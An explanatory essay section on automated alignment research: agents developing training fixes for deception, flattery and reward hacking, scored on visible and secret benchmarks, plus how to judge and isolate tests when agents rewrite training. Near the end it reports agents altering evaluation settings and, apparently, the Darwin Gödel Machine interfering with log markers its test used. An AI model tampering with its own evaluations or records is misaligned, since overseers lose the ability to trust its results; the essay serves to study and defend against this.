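Agents already make progress on safety problems where a benchmark can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that developed training methods to reduce ten known problems in small language models, including deception, flattery and reward hacking. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read papers, proposed methods and trained a model for about 30 minutes per attempt.

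For each problem, the agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks but not the benchmark questions. A method's score on each benchmark was the share it closed of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which rewards balanced progress. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks gets 0.40, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.57. If the result on any benchmark does not improve, the overall score is zero. In a separate comparison, agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised.

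The researchers kept the existence of a further benchmark secret from the agents. For each of the ten problems, the method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks beat the untrained model on the secret one. The researchers then used the secret benchmark to choose which methods to test further, so they needed another test that had not influenced any choice. They used Petri, in which an AI auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. The chosen methods did better than the original models in almost every comparison, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

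The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who proposed ideas for seven of the ten problems. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' figure is also the highest of roughly 150 scores. If 150 equally good methods were scored with random errors that had a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average.

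In an earlier experiment, nine agents worked on a method for training a model without correct labels. Anthropic reports that after 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000, the agents had closed 97% of the gap between a simple baseline and a model trained on the correct labels. The researchers could measure this precisely because the correct labels existed.

Neither experiment shows that a safety improvement will last through later generations. Anthropic notes that the August study did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A successor would normally go through such training, so passing the test beforehand is weak evidence about the resulting model.

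### Judging research without a benchmark

Many AI safety questions have no benchmark, so somebody has to judge whether the research is sound. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues rank sources of judgement from most to least reliable, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's assessment of its own work. They find that systems have improved most where the source is most reliable.

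Chen and colleagues also note that automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit. An AI system that is good at doing research may not be reliable at reviewing it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may misjudge the work and miss its errors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner cite this argument as a reason to start with problems that have objective benchmarks. A certificate could similarly accept automated changes only where a reliable test exists, but it would then exclude much of the work that determines how the next model is trained.

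### When the method of improvement changes

Testing a finished model also reveals little about a change to the process that will produce later models. Pu and colleagues warn that such a change may invalidate earlier checks, and they cite a case in which acceptance test scores rose while correctness, measured independently of the test, fell.

Pu and colleagues propose starting from one model, running the old and new methods of improvement separately for several rounds on equal budgets, and comparing the resulting models on a common outside test. Inspectors could use this when agents rewrite the training recipe, since it would show how the change affects later generations. Each comparison would require two lines of development and would cover only as many generations as the researchers were willing to run. Pu and colleagues also find that existing studies of changed improvement methods mostly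 measure gains in ability, and give less attention to whether safety limits still hold and whether people can still intervene.

### Keeping the test out of reach

A sound test gives no protection if the agents being tested can alter it. According to OpenAI, its agents changed evaluation settings on the company's research computers in July 2026. The test must therefore be kept where the agents cannot access it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used the operating system to isolate their secret benchmark from the agents, and had a separate program score the trained models.

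The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers show that isolating the test program may not be enough. The logs and other records that the test uses must also come from software that the agents cannot edit. For rival states to rely on the certificate, the developer would also have to be unable to alter these records, which would require independent hardware that engineers are still trying to build.
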